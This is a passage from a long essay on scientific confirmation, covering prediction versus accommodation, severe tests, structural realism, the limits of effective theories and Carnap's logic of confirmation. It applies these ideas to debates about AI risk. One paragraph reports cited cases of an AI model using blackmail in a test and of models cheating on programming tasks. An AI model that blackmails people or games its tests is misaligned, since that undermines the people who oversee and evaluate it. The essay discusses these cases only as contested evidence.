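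Anyone who has both curves can do this calculation, and then it doesn't matter who saw which data when. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all the data. If other people can't inspect the two theories or the methods behind them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and they have no similar evidence about Annie. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

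Yudkowsky's theory is hard to inspect for adjustable parts. He told Ngo that to understand utility as he did, people would have to do homework exercises that he didn't know how to prescribe. If a theory's user can't write down all its adjustable parts, nobody else can count them, and a record of correct predictions is the best substitute for counting.

Even a full count of a model's parameters can mislead. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits noisy data exactly and still does well on new data. This is puzzling if one expects simpler models to generalize better. With such models, engineers learn more from testing on data kept out of training than from counting parameters.

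The philosopher Deborah Mayo takes the broader view that evidence should be judged by how severe the test was. A test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it had the hypothesis been false. Advance predictions are often severe tests, but so are some accommodations. If a teacher calculates from a class's exam scores that the average is 1,100, the conclusion comes entirely from the data it fits. It is still about as well supported as a claim can be, because a wrong average wouldn't have fitted the scores.

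Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. If upbringing has no effect, and chance produces a "significant" correlation 5 per cent of the time, a researcher who checks 200 such pairs will still find about ten. A researcher who picks out those ten afterwards hasn't tested them severely, because he or she would have found some correlations even if upbringing had no effect.

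By this standard, people's attempts to get around regulations are a very weak test of expected utility, because nearly every account of human behavior implies them. The standard is also more lenient than Ngo's in one way, because it doesn't require waiting for new data. Someone could take a large set of existing records of human choices, work out values from half of them, and check whether those values fit the other half better than a rival theory does.

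Advance predictions also have weaknesses. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, points out that scientists compete to make successful predictions, and that over a long period some will succeed whether or not their theories are true. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, for example, at least one will probably get nine or more right, and that is the person everybody hears about. Syrjänen concludes that novel prediction has at most a modest advantage, and recommends judging the theory itself by how accurately, specifically and widely it predicts. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues in favour of accommodation that nobody can have faked data to suit a theory that didn't exist yet.

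### A prediction about bacteria

Wentworth tried to give Ngo the kind of prediction he had asked for. A bacterium needs energy, carried by the molecule ATP, and supplies such as amino acids and fats for its membrane. It can often turn chemical A into B and B back into A, because its surroundings are sometimes rich in one and sometimes in the other. Running both reactions at once would waste energy, so Wentworth predicted that the cell will suppress one of them.

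Utility, even without probabilities, extends this to the whole cell. Wentworth predicted that at any given time, biologists can assign a value to every chemical such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose turning A into B uses up one ATP, and turning B back into A neither uses nor makes any. If the cell runs the first reaction, B must be worth at least as much as A and an ATP together. If it also runs the second, A must be worth at least as much as B. Both hold only if ATP's value is zero or negative, so a cell that runs both reactions while short of energy would contradict the prediction.

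Wentworth expected occasional exceptions. Cells burn energy to hold a concentration steady or respond quickly to changes, for example, and his simple model leaves out the value of doing so. If the prediction failed somewhere, he wrote, the cell was probably doing something useful there that biologists hadn't yet understood.

Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, objected that this made the theory sound compatible with any result, since a cell that wastes nothing would confirm it and any apparent waste would be assumed to have a hidden purpose. Shimi asked which part of the theory could turn out wrong. Wentworth answered that the hidden purpose was also a prediction. If biologists investigate an apparent waste and find no purpose, he wrote, that is "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

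Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way when he inferred Vulcan, but his prediction was easier to refute because astronomers knew roughly how massive the planet had to be and where to look for it. Researchers looking for "something useful that nobody has understood yet" have no comparable description to guide them. Wentworth's answer makes the theory refutable in principle, but a determined defender could keep the search going for a very long time.

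Biologists had been using closely related ideas for decades. They model a cell's whole chemistry by assuming the cell grows as fast as its food allows. Warren and Jones (2007), in *Duality, thermodynamics, and the linear programming problem in constraint-based models of metabolism*, showed that every such model also assigns a value to each chemical. At the optimum, no one-way reaction inside the cell runs if it would lose value. They credit the first use of these values, which economists call shadow prices, to Varma and Palsson in 1993. For a cell that maximizes growth, Wentworth's prediction is therefore close to a theorem. The bridging premise is that real cells do maximize growth, which Warren and Jones call "pure biology". They report that this premise works well in controlled experiments and may not hold elsewhere.

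Reznik, Mehta and Segrè (2013), in *Flux Imbalance Analysis and the Sensitivity of Cellular Growth*, calculated such values for chemicals in yeast and compared them with earlier experiments on which chemicals limited its growth. The more valuable a chemical was in the model, the more it tended to limit growth. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.74 when nitrogen was scarce, 0.66 for phosphate and 0.59 for glucose, though these figures rest on only 12, 17 and 7 chemicals. The researchers also expected cells to control the amounts of valuable chemicals closely, and in the gut bacterium *E. coli* the amounts of more valuable chemicals varied less after a sudden change in food.

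The main exception in yeast was glutamate. In the model, glutamate limited growth when glucose was scarce, but its measured concentration fell as the yeast grew faster, the opposite of what a limiting chemical should do. The biologists who had made the measurements suggested that the cells might have had too much nitrogen for the little carbon available. That may well be right, but it is also the kind of after-the-fact explanation that worried Shimi.

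This is real but indirect support for Wentworth. Reznik and colleagues tested what the values imply about growth and concentrations, but did not check reaction by reaction whether cells suppress the wasteful ones. Their results also involve no probabilities, and Wentworth noted that his prediction tests only utility. To test *expected* utility, biologists would have to study something like stored fat, and ask whether its value is a weighted average of its values in the different futures the organism might face. A biologist who had never heard of expected utility would also expect natural selection to remove waste from bacteria, so the prediction does little to favour Yudkowsky's theory over plain Darwinism. It does even less to show what training does to an AI.

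### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a harsher version of Ngo's complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published that November. They were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argued that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote that they did not expect direct evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist. But they argued that a theory about today's training methods should make testable predictions about today's systems, and that if it makes none it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

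Barnett and colleagues also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave well toward people, and then maintained that their theories had been compatible with the new evidence all along. Yudkowsky and Soares regard friendliness as weak evidence about a model's motives, since companies train their models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

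People who share Yudkowsky's worries had already faced this charge in online discussions, and they reply that a prediction can help decide between two views only if the views differ on it. Suppose a room is on fire. One person says that the fire will grow and kill the dog inside, another that it will soon go out, and a third that it will grow but the dog will somehow be fine. If the fire grows, the second person is proved wrong. The first and third both expected it to grow, so the result favours neither of them over the other, and the third can't fairly accuse the first of making no predictions. In Bayesian terms, if two theories each gave a result a probability of 95 per cent, observing that result doesn't change the odds between them.

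The logic of this reply is correct, so friendly chatbots can't count in favour of an optimist if the pessimist's theory made them equally likely. But it doesn't justify confidence on either side. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth should be able to point to it in the sky beforehand, because the knowledge that would justify such certainty would also reveal the asteroid's path. Someone who can't may still be right, but needs another justification for the 99 per cent, as does an optimist who is equally sure that all will be well.

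It is also unclear whether the two sides expect the same things from current systems. Barnett and colleagues think the book's theory most naturally implies that people would by now be catching AI systems plotting against them, but that people rarely if ever do. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases they think fit their theory, including a model that used blackmail in a test, models that cheated on programming tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They describe these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues consider the same behaviour distinctly human, since people blackmail and cheat, and Hitler was a person.

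Both sides are deriving predictions from their theories after seeing the results, which Ngo warned about in 2021. The next such incident would count as evidence only if they wrote down beforehand how a model with an alien drive would behave differently from one with a human drive.

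## The case for crediting only what was tested

A theory can make a surprising prediction, pass the test, and still be wrong about what the world contains. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) listed a dozen once-successful theories whose central entities, as far as anyone can now tell, never existed. Medieval astronomers believed that crystal spheres carried the planets. Chemists believed that phlogiston left a material as it burned. Physicists believed in caloric, a fluid of heat, and in the ether, a substance that filled all space and carried light.

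The list supports the pessimistic induction, the argument that because so many successful theories turned out to be false, today's probably will too. Worrall, in *Philosophy of Science* (2002), points out that a weaker conclusion is troubling enough, namely that we have no good grounds for expecting current theories to be exceptions.

Laudan chose the theories on his list because they had failed, so the list can't show how often successful theories fail. Some of them, such as the theory of the four humours in medicine, also predicted very little by modern standards. Defenders of realism therefore limit their claim to mature sciences. Laudan replied that they tend to define a mature science as one whose theories carry over into their successors, which makes the claim true by definition. Realists also can't dismiss the ether as a weak theory from an immature science. Laudan cites the physicist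 James Clerk Maxwell's remark that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

### The bright spot

In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a competition at the Academy of Sciences in Paris with a theory of light as waves in the ether. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, a small disc held in front of a lamp must have a bright spot in the middle of its shadow. Poisson thought this refuted the theory. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment with a disc 2 mm wide and found the spot.

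The spot appears because light spreads into the shadow from all around the rim of the disc. The centre of the shadow is equally far from every point on the rim, so the waves arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Away from the centre, they fall out of step. If the disc has radius a and the screen is a distance z behind it, light reaching a point at distance y from the centre travels about 2ay/z further from the far side of the rim than from the near side. For green light and a screen one metre behind Arago's disc, the waves first cancel about 0.19 mm from the centre, so the spot is about 0.4 mm across.

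This calculation uses the wavelength, the distances and the rule that waves add up. It doesn't use anything about what the ether consists of. In the 1860s Maxwell proposed that light consists of changing electric and magnetic fields, and that theory gives the same spot. The two theories also agree about reflection. Fresnel's formula for the share of light that a surface sends straight back is

R = ((n − 1)/(n + 1))²,

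where n measures how much the material slows light. For glass n is about 1.5, so R is 4 per cent, and Maxwell's theory gives 4 per cent as well. According to Worrall, the two theories agree exactly wherever both make predictions.

The ether also had implications of its own. If it fills space, the Earth moves through it at about 30 km per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. A beam of light should then take slightly longer to go out and back along the Earth's direction of motion than across it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent two beams along 11-metre paths at right angles and brought them together to make a pattern of light and dark fringes. Turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern by

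2Lv²/(λc²) = 0.4 of a fringe,

where L is the length of each path, v the Earth's speed, λ the wavelength and c the speed of light. They reported that the real shift was less than a twentieth of that. The bright spot had never given any support to this implication, because its derivation didn't depend on a material ether.

Worrall concluded that people should believe in the structure of a successful theory, meaning the relations its equations express, and stay undecided about the things those equations relate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* dates this proposal to 1989, but Worrall found an earlier version in the work of the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. Poincaré thought that Fresnel's equations described real relations, and that words such as "motion" were only "names of the images we substituted for the real objects".

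Worrall admits that Fresnel's equations are unusual in having passed into Maxwell's theory unchanged. Einstein's theories, by contrast, changed every precise prediction of Newton's, usually by too little to measure. Worrall leaves it open whether structural realism can cover all such changes. Stemeroff (2022) takes another objection from the philosopher Stathis Psillos, that scientists might keep old equations simply because they are useful. If so, the equations' survival would not be evidence that they describe reality.

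### Choosing the working parts in advance

Psillos and Philip Kitcher think success supports more than the equations. On their view, it supports whatever claims the successful predictions needed, including claims about what exists. One of Psillos's examples is the speed of sound. Newton's calculation assumed that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave squeezes it, which gives about 280 metres per second at 0°C, but the measured speed is 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, realised that the wave squeezes the air too quickly for heat to escape. The air warms up and becomes harder to compress, which multiplies the speed by the square root of 1.4 and gives the right answer. This calculation required the heat to stay in the air, but it didn't require heat to be a fluid.

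The ether is harder to sort in this way. In *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, Stanford (2003) notes that Psillos, unlike Kitcher, thinks the ether played a crucial part in the success of the wave theory. Psillos defends the theory by arguing that "ether" referred to what physicists now call the electromagnetic field. Nineteenth-century physicists were wrong to believe that the ether was a mechanical substance, but on this account the theory's success never depended on that belief.

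Stanford objects that people can sort a theory this way only by looking back from a later one. Nineteenth-century physicists considered whether light could travel without a mechanical medium and decided that it couldn't. Maxwell ended *A Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) by arguing that energy takes time to pass from one body to another and must be in some medium on the way. A physicist who followed Psillos's advice in 1873 would therefore have put the mechanical medium among the working parts. Stanford concludes that history supports a new pessimistic induction, about whether people can tell at the time which of their beliefs a theory's success depends on. This is a worse problem than Laudan's list for anyone judging an untested implication, because they have to decide before the later theory exists.

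Peter Vickers offers a partial answer in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2013). People can look for the parts of a theory that a successful prediction didn't need, rather than identify the parts that deserve belief. They can replace an assumption with a rival and check whether the prediction still follows. Fresnel in effect did this. In 1818 he thought of the ether as a fluid, and within a few years he had switched to something more like a solid to explain polarization, but the calculation of the bright spot stayed the same. Poincaré wrote in 1902, three years before Einstein's special theory of relativity, that people would one day throw the ether aside as useless.

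Poincaré already knew about Michelson and Morley's result, however, and many physicists went on believing in the ether. Vickers's method also requires somebody to think of the rival assumption. Maxwell could replace one mechanical medium with another, but he didn't seriously consider a wave without any medium. The method can therefore show that a success doesn't support some part of a theory, but it can't guarantee that the rest is true. It still helps with untested implications by identifying some whose credibility came from successes that didn't depend on them.

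Laudan pointed out that if tests cover only some parts of a theory, people have no grounds for believing the untested parts, however successful the theory is. He meant this as a warning to realists, who want success to support a theory's deepest claims.

### Laws that hold in arranged conditions

Even the parts of a framework that produced its successful predictions may succeed only in certain conditions. In *The Dappled World* (1999), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that the laws of physics hold mainly inside what she calls nomological machines. These are stable arrangements of parts, shielded from outside influences, that produce regular behaviour. People build most of them, in laboratories and factories. The solar system is a rare natural example, because its few massive bodies move through almost empty space, far from everything else.

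Cartwright contrasts it with the philosopher Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blowing about in a windy square. No physicist can predict where the note will land. Most would say that it still obeys Newton's second law, and that the forces on it are just too complicated to calculate. Cartwright answers that the evidence for the law comes from cases in which somebody could write down the forces, so believing that it also governs the banknote goes beyond that evidence.

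Aeroplanes fly through the open air, which suggests that the laws apply more widely than Cartwright allows. But Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company that specialises in turbulence, says in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* (Kovac, 2026) that roughly half the time and cost of developing a new aeroplane goes on physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests. Beroz blames bad software rather than the laws, but whatever the cause, engineers don't rely on the equations alone when they can build a model and test it.

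John Norton argues more generally in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that every good induction depends on a local fact about its subject, and that no universal rule about evidence can replace such facts. As in Goodman's example of copper and third sons, he compares two similar inferences, only one of which is good. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can infer that all do, because samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties. But if some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, we can't infer that all do, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

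On this view, people should ask which fact about the subject connects the old cases with the new one, rather than asking in general whether a framework's success justifies belief in its next implication. A bridging premise is a fact of this sort. Critics object that chemists know only by induction that elements are uniform, so this fact needs another to support it, and so on without end. Norton replies that facts can support one another, like the stones of an arch. This won't satisfy a determined sceptic, but the uniformity of elements is enough for a chemist to infer the melting point of the next sample of bismuth.

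### Theories that state their own limits

Physicists can sometimes put such a fact in numbers. An effective theory describes a system at one scale and leaves out smaller details, whose effect physicists can estimate. Quanta Magazine's *Theory of Fluids Enters the 21st Century* (2026) explains how Kenneth Wilson turned this idea into a method in the 1970s. A physicist first identifies the system's symmetries, which are changes that make no difference to it, such as a quarter turn of a square. The symmetries determine which terms can appear in the equations. The physicist then calculates how each term grows or shrinks at larger scales. Most shrink almost to nothing, and the few that remain make up the effective theory. Smaller details, such as the atoms, affect the size of the remaining terms but not which terms remain.

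In 2015 a group led by Hong Liu at MIT used several symmetries of fluids to derive the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers had been using since the nineteenth century. The important one is that two parcels of a fluid can change places without requiring energy, while exchanging two pieces of a solid would break or strain it. The derivation explains why oil, water and mercury flow in such similar ways despite their very different molecules. It also gives a reason to trust the equations for a liquid that nobody has made yet, provided the liquid has the same symmetries.

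The equations belong to a series. In slides for a physics colloquium, Kovtun starts with Euler's equations for fluids without viscosity, adds viscosity to get the Navier–Stokes equations, and adds further corrections to get the Burnett equations. In a gas, the size of these corrections depends on the distance a molecule travels between collisions divided by the size of the object or channel, so an engineer can estimate it before testing anything. In air at sea level, that distance is about 70 billionths of a metre. The ratio is 0.00000007 for a wing one metre across and 0.07 for a channel a thousandth of a millimetre wide, where engineers begin to see errors.

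Newton's theory of gravity came without an estimate of its own error. General relativity implies that the relative error in Newton's law is roughly 1.5 km divided by the distance from the Sun. That is about 26 parts in a billion for Mercury and a third of one part in a billion for Neptune. Newton's law is therefore nearly 80 times more accurate at Neptune's distance, so Le Verrier could rely on it much more safely when he predicted Neptune in 1846 than when he applied it to Mercury in 1859.

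Le Verrier couldn't have known this, because the 1.5 km comes from a formula that contains the speed of light, which plays no part in Newton's theory of gravity. Stanford's complaint about hindsight thus applies to a theory's range as well as to its parts. People can state the limits of the fluid equations in advance because they know about molecules from other evidence.

### Water and infinite speed

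For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are

ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, ρ its density, p the pressure, μ the viscosity and f any outside force. The left side of the first equation is mass times acceleration for a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation keeps the parcel's volume constant. People use these equations with great success to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow.

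Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations could ever reach infinite speed. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can, with a computer-checked proof that its AI system had found. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest while a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches until it is long and thin. As it shrinks, its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves this for every positive viscosity, so making the fluid thicker doesn't prevent it.

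The energy stays finite throughout. For example, if a ball of fluid doubles its speed each time its width halves, each halving cuts its mass to an eighth and quadruples the square of its speed, so its kinetic energy halves.

Nobody has concluded that water in a pipe might reach infinite speed. The equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale and its density as constant, and for real water both assumptions fail long before the speed becomes infinite. In a swirl so small that viscosity matters about as much as inertia, the speed is roughly μ/ρ divided by the swirl's width. For water, μ/ρ is about a millionth of a square metre per second, so a swirl one nanometre wide would move at about 1,000 metres per second. It would be only three or four molecules across, too few to treat as a continuous fluid. Its speed would also be approaching the speed of sound in water, about 1,480 metres per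 second, where the assumption of constant density starts to fail.

Braunstein (2026), in *Physical completion of the Navier-Stokes equations*, similarly traces the difficulty of the mathematical problem to two idealisations, zero temperature and infinite resolution, and notes that no physical fluid satisfies either. Molecules in a real fluid jostle at random because the fluid is warm, and the fluid's swirls can't be smaller than its molecules. Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac that the equations have "a certain regime of validity". Kovac's other experts also expected little immediate change in engineering.

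The infinite speeds follow from the equations by proof, so they are as secure as any framework's implications could be. The equations also have an excellent record, which is why engineers trust them for wings. But the bridging premise is very nearly true of air around a wing and false of water in a swirl three molecules wide, so more wind-tunnel tests wouldn't make the infinite speeds any more believable.

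This case is easy to judge because people know what fluids consist of and how large the molecules are. They don't know nearly as much about what underlies preferences and goals, so they can't calculate the conditions under which expected utility, for example, stops describing an agent.

### The premise that nothing else matters more

A framework can also be correct throughout its range and still mislead people when something outside it determines what happens. Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about whether this was true of Yudkowsky's old argument about self-improving AI, which deep learning had overtaken by producing powerful systems another way.

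Yudkowsky explained the mistake with his Law of Earlier Failure, according to which people usually fail at some boring point before they reach the interesting part of a problem, where they like to imagine failing. A company may worry about how its app will cope with a million users and then collapse because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. Its ideas about coping with a million users may still have been correct. In the same way, he told Ngo, getting results by "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something" (TPUs are Google's AI chips) did not show that the idea of self-improvement was flawed. He insisted that making a correct argument about the wrong subject is a very different failure from making a wrong argument about the right one, and that the lessons are different too.

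Ngo thought the difference was mainly one of wording. With the premise that he considered missing, the forecast would go like this:

1. Once AI systems can improve their own design well enough, their abilities will grow very quickly.
2. Nothing else will break this picture or make it much less relevant.
3. So self-improvement is the main thing to understand about how AI will develop.

Deep learning was evidence against the second step but not the first. Ngo argued that any version of the argument that includes the second step is incorrect. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed the third step in that form, and that he had always presented self-improvement as a way for AI to go much further once it was capable enough, not as the way it would reach human level. That claim remains open, and it has become more pressing now that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

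Physical predictions need a similar premise, which the philosopher Carl Hempel discussed in *Provisos* (1988). Newton's theory predicts how two stars will circle each other only if no other force, such as a magnetic one, affects them noticeably, and the theory can't establish that none does. Astronomers can at least look for other forces one at a time, but someone forecasting a technology can't check inventions that nobody has made yet.

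Ngo argued that people can still allow for surprises without knowing what they will be. Someone in 2008 who learned that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, but not what it was, should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to the subject. He thought that Yudkowsky's argument from goal-directed AI to human extinction needed the same kind of premise, so the chance of another surprise should weaken it too. Yudkowsky agreed that another revolution might well come. But he compared counting on it to bring a particular benefit to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball has come up 37, and asked why the surprise should affect that part of his theory in particular.

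A surprise can reduce confidence in a forecast without favouring any particular rival. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure of an argument about self-improvement and, independently, 60 per cent sure that nothing else will matter more. The argument then justifies only 57 per cent confidence in the forecast. The remaining 43 per cent covers every other way things could go, including some worse ones.

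## Does evidence for a theory support its untested consequences?

The disagreement about trusting a framework beyond its tests depends partly on a point of logic. Suppose evidence E supports a theory T, and T entails an untested implication U, so that U must be true if T is. It seems obvious that E also supports U.

Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, required any account of evidence to meet the special consequence condition, under which whatever confirms a theory also confirms everything the theory entails. He argued that a consequence only repeats all or part of what the theory already claims. People seem to rely on this condition when they see white swans, conclude that all swans are white, and expect the next swan to be white.

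Hempel also considered the reverse rule, that evidence for a claim supports any stronger theory that entails the claim. The rule has some appeal, since experiments that support Galileo's law of falling bodies also seem to support Newton's law of gravitation. But combined with the special consequence condition, it implies that any observation supports any claim. For example, seeing a raven supports "this is a raven". The reverse rule implies that it also supports the stronger claim "this is a raven, and Hooke's law of springs is true". The special consequence condition then implies that it supports Hooke's law. Hempel therefore rejected the reverse rule and kept the special consequence condition.

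### High probability passes down, but a boost may not

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed in 1950 that the answer depends on which kind of confirmation people mean. If T entails U, then U is true in every situation in which T is true, so

P(U | E) ≥ P(T | E).

If a theory is 95 per cent probable given the evidence, each of its consequences is at least that probable. The special consequence condition therefore holds for absolute confirmation, but Carnap found that it fails for incremental confirmation, which only requires the evidence to raise a hypothesis's probability.

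Pierre-Simon Laplace's account of sound can illustrate this, with invented numbers. Laplace believed that heat stays in the air when a sound wave squeezes it (A), and that heat is a fluid (B). Let T be the claim that both are true. Suppose a physicist gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.2, and thinks they are independent, so T starts at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The physicist then learns that the speed of sound matches Laplace's calculation. Suppose this match was certain if A is true and had a probability of 0.25 otherwise. Its overall probability was 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so A rises to 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 and T rises to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, an increase of 60 per cent. But B, which is a consequence of T, stays at 0.2 because the match was equally likely whether or not heat is a fluid.

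Evidence can support a theory while counting against something the theory entails. Suppose someone has stolen a painting from a country house. The detective thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the gardener did it (T), a 0.5 chance that another member of staff did, and a 0.4 chance that an outsider did. T entails that a member of staff did it (U), which has a probability of 0.6. The detective then finds muddy footprints in the hall. The probability of finding them is 1 if the gardener did it, 0.2 if another member of staff did, and 0.75 if an outsider did. The footprints therefore raise the probability of T from 0.1 to 0.2 but lower the probability of U from 0.6 to 0.4.

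In 100 such thefts, the gardener would be guilty in 10 and leave mud in all of them. Other staff would be guilty in 50 and leave mud in 10, and outsiders would be guilty in 40 and leave mud in 30. The gardener is guilty in 10 of the 50 thefts with mud, so the probability of T has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. But the probability that another member of staff is guilty has fallen by more, from 0.5 to 0.2, so the probability of U, that some member of staff is guilty, has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4.

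Carnap's example was a chess tournament with ten equally good players. Five are from out of town: three senior women and two junior men. The five locals are two senior men, two junior women and a junior man. As Earman and Salmon explain in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, learning that a woman won raises the probability that an out-of-towner won from 0.5 to 0.6. It lowers the probability that an out-of-towner or a senior won from 0.7 to 0.6.

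The arithmetic behind these cases is simple. U can be true along with T or without it, so

change in U = change in T + change in "U without T".

In the theft, T gained 0.1 and "U without T" lost 0.3, so U lost 0.2. Yablo and Fitelson, in *When Confirmation Transmits*, prove an equivalent result and construct a case close to the worst possible, in which a theory's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5 while that of one of its consequences falls from 0.99 to 0.5. They also describe a condition, due to the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, under which the consequence can't lose probability. If T is now more probable than U was before the evidence, U must have gained, because U follows from T and so is at least as probable. For example, if U started at 0.3 and the evidence has raised T to 0.6, U has at least doubled.

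Philosophers still disagree about what Hempel meant. Carnap thought Hempel had switched from one kind of confirmation to the other without noticing. Huber (2007), in *Hempel's logic of confirmation*, reads Hempel more charitably, as having something like high probability in mind when he wrote the condition. But Hempel also wanted one black raven to confirm that all ravens are black, and as Earman and Salmon point out, one raven can't make that probable. Hempel accepted Carnap's general approach in 1964. Salmon, in *Confirmation and Relevance*, writes that Hempel did so so calmly that one may wonder whether he saw how much followed from it.

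A theory's success in one case doesn't automatically support its prediction about the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives the example of a company whose revenue has risen. This is some evidence that every company in its sector grew. But the company may have taken customers from a competitor, so its growth can also make it less likely that the competitor grew. Suppose the sector has only two companies, and the chance that both grew is 0.2, that only the first did is 0.35, that only the second did is 0.35, and that neither did is 0.1. Learning that the first company grew raises the probability that both did from 0.2 to 0.36, but lowers the probability that the second did from 0.55 to 0.36. A white swan does support the expectation that the next will be white, because one swan being white doesn't prevent another from being white.

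### Claims that get a free ride

If a theory entails some evidence, so does the same theory with any other claim added to it. Newton's law of gravity together with the claim that octopuses dream predicts the same tides as Newton's law alone. If evidence confirms every theory that entails it, the tides therefore confirm the combined theory, even though they are not evidence that octopuses dream. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction, or tacking.

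Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, accept that Bayesians can't avoid the problem entirely, because the tides do raise the probability of the enlarged theory. But they show that the enlarged theory gains less than the original. Its increase equals the original theory's increase multiplied by the probability of the added claim given that theory. In the example about sound, A gained 0.3, and A and B together gained 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The enlarged theory also gets less support on a measure that compares how well a theory and its denial predict the evidence. But if support is the ratio of the new probability to the old, the two theories get equal support, since both A and the combination became 1.6 times as probable.

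In *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, Gemes considers it more important that the added claim gains nothing. In his example, two sisters, Laura and Sophie, have taken the bar exam, and we learn only that either Laura passed or Sophie failed. If each had an even chance of passing, independently of the other, this news raises the probability that both passed from 1/4 to 1/3 but lowers the probability that Sophie passed from 1/2 to 1/3. Gemes proposes that evidence "really confirms" a theory only if it raises the probability of every part of it. Without some rule of this kind, he argues, it's hard to see why anyone should care whether past observations confirm a general law, since people mainly want to apply the law to cases they haven't observed.

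This proposal needs a sensible definition of "part". Karl Popper and David Miller argued in 1983 that evidence never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond it. They divided a theory T into "T or E" and "T or not E", where E is the evidence. E proves the first part, and it lowers the probability of the second unless E was already certain or makes T certain. In the theft example, the probability that the gardener did it or there was no mud falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Richard Jeffrey replied that people mean something else by the part of a theory that goes beyond the evidence. If the evidence is that a hundred swans are white, they mean the claim that all the other swans are white too. Gemes likewise excludes artificial "or" claims from a theory's parts.

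Evidence can raise the probability of an untested part of a theory if that part is connected to a tested one. Suppose that in the example about sound, B has a probability of 0.35 if A is true and 0.05 if A is false, so its overall probability is still 0.2. If the speed of sound affects the probability of B only through A, that probability now rises to 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.29. Dietrich and Moretti (2005), in *On coherent sets and the transmission of confirmation*, show more generally that support passes from one hypothesis to any other that coheres with it strongly enough.

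People who trust a simple theory beyond its tests are relying on such a connection. They think one pattern lies behind all of the theory's successes, so its parts are either all true or all false. They may be right, but the test didn't establish the connection, which was already built into the probabilities of 0.35 and 0.05. A critic who considers A and B independent can accept the same measurement without changing the probability they assign to B.

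### Finding the part that a test reaches

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour proposed a method, called bootstrapping, for working out which of a theory's claims a test bears on. The tester uses the data and some of the theory's claims to calculate the quantities in another claim, then checks whether the calculated values fit that claim. The data support the claim only if different data could have contradicted it.

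According to the gas law, a gas's pressure times its volume, divided by its temperature, stays constant. For a sample at 100 kilopascals, 3 litres and 300 kelvins, the constant is 1. If someone squeezes the gas to 2 litres and heats it to 400 kelvins, the law implies a pressure of 200 kilopascals. A reading of 150 would contradict the law, so a reading of 200 supports it. But no pressure reading could have contradicted a claim about octopuses, so the reading of 200 wouldn't support such a claim even if someone added it to the gas law.

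Several critics objected that Glymour's method has much the same difficulties as the account it was meant to replace, partly because it lets testers rely on auxiliary assumptions. Suppose someone claims that every gas contains an invisible spirit, that the amount of spirit equals pressure times volume divided by temperature, and that this amount never changes. If we measure the pressure, volume and temperature of a sealed gas at two different times, we calculate the same amount of spirit both times. The amounts could have differed, so the claim that the amount never changes has passed Glymour's kind of test. But nobody has tested the assumption that links spirit to pressure, volume and temperature, and nobody can without a second way of measuring spirit.

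The method also needs a rule against circular tests, in which the assumptions already entail the claim under test. Even when it correctly identifies which part of a theory is being tested, it doesn't assign that part a probability. It is still useful as a habit: before treating a framework's success as evidence for an untested implication, someone can trace the calculation behind that success and check whether any result would have counted against the claims from which the implication follows.

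### Assumptions that change between the test and the prediction

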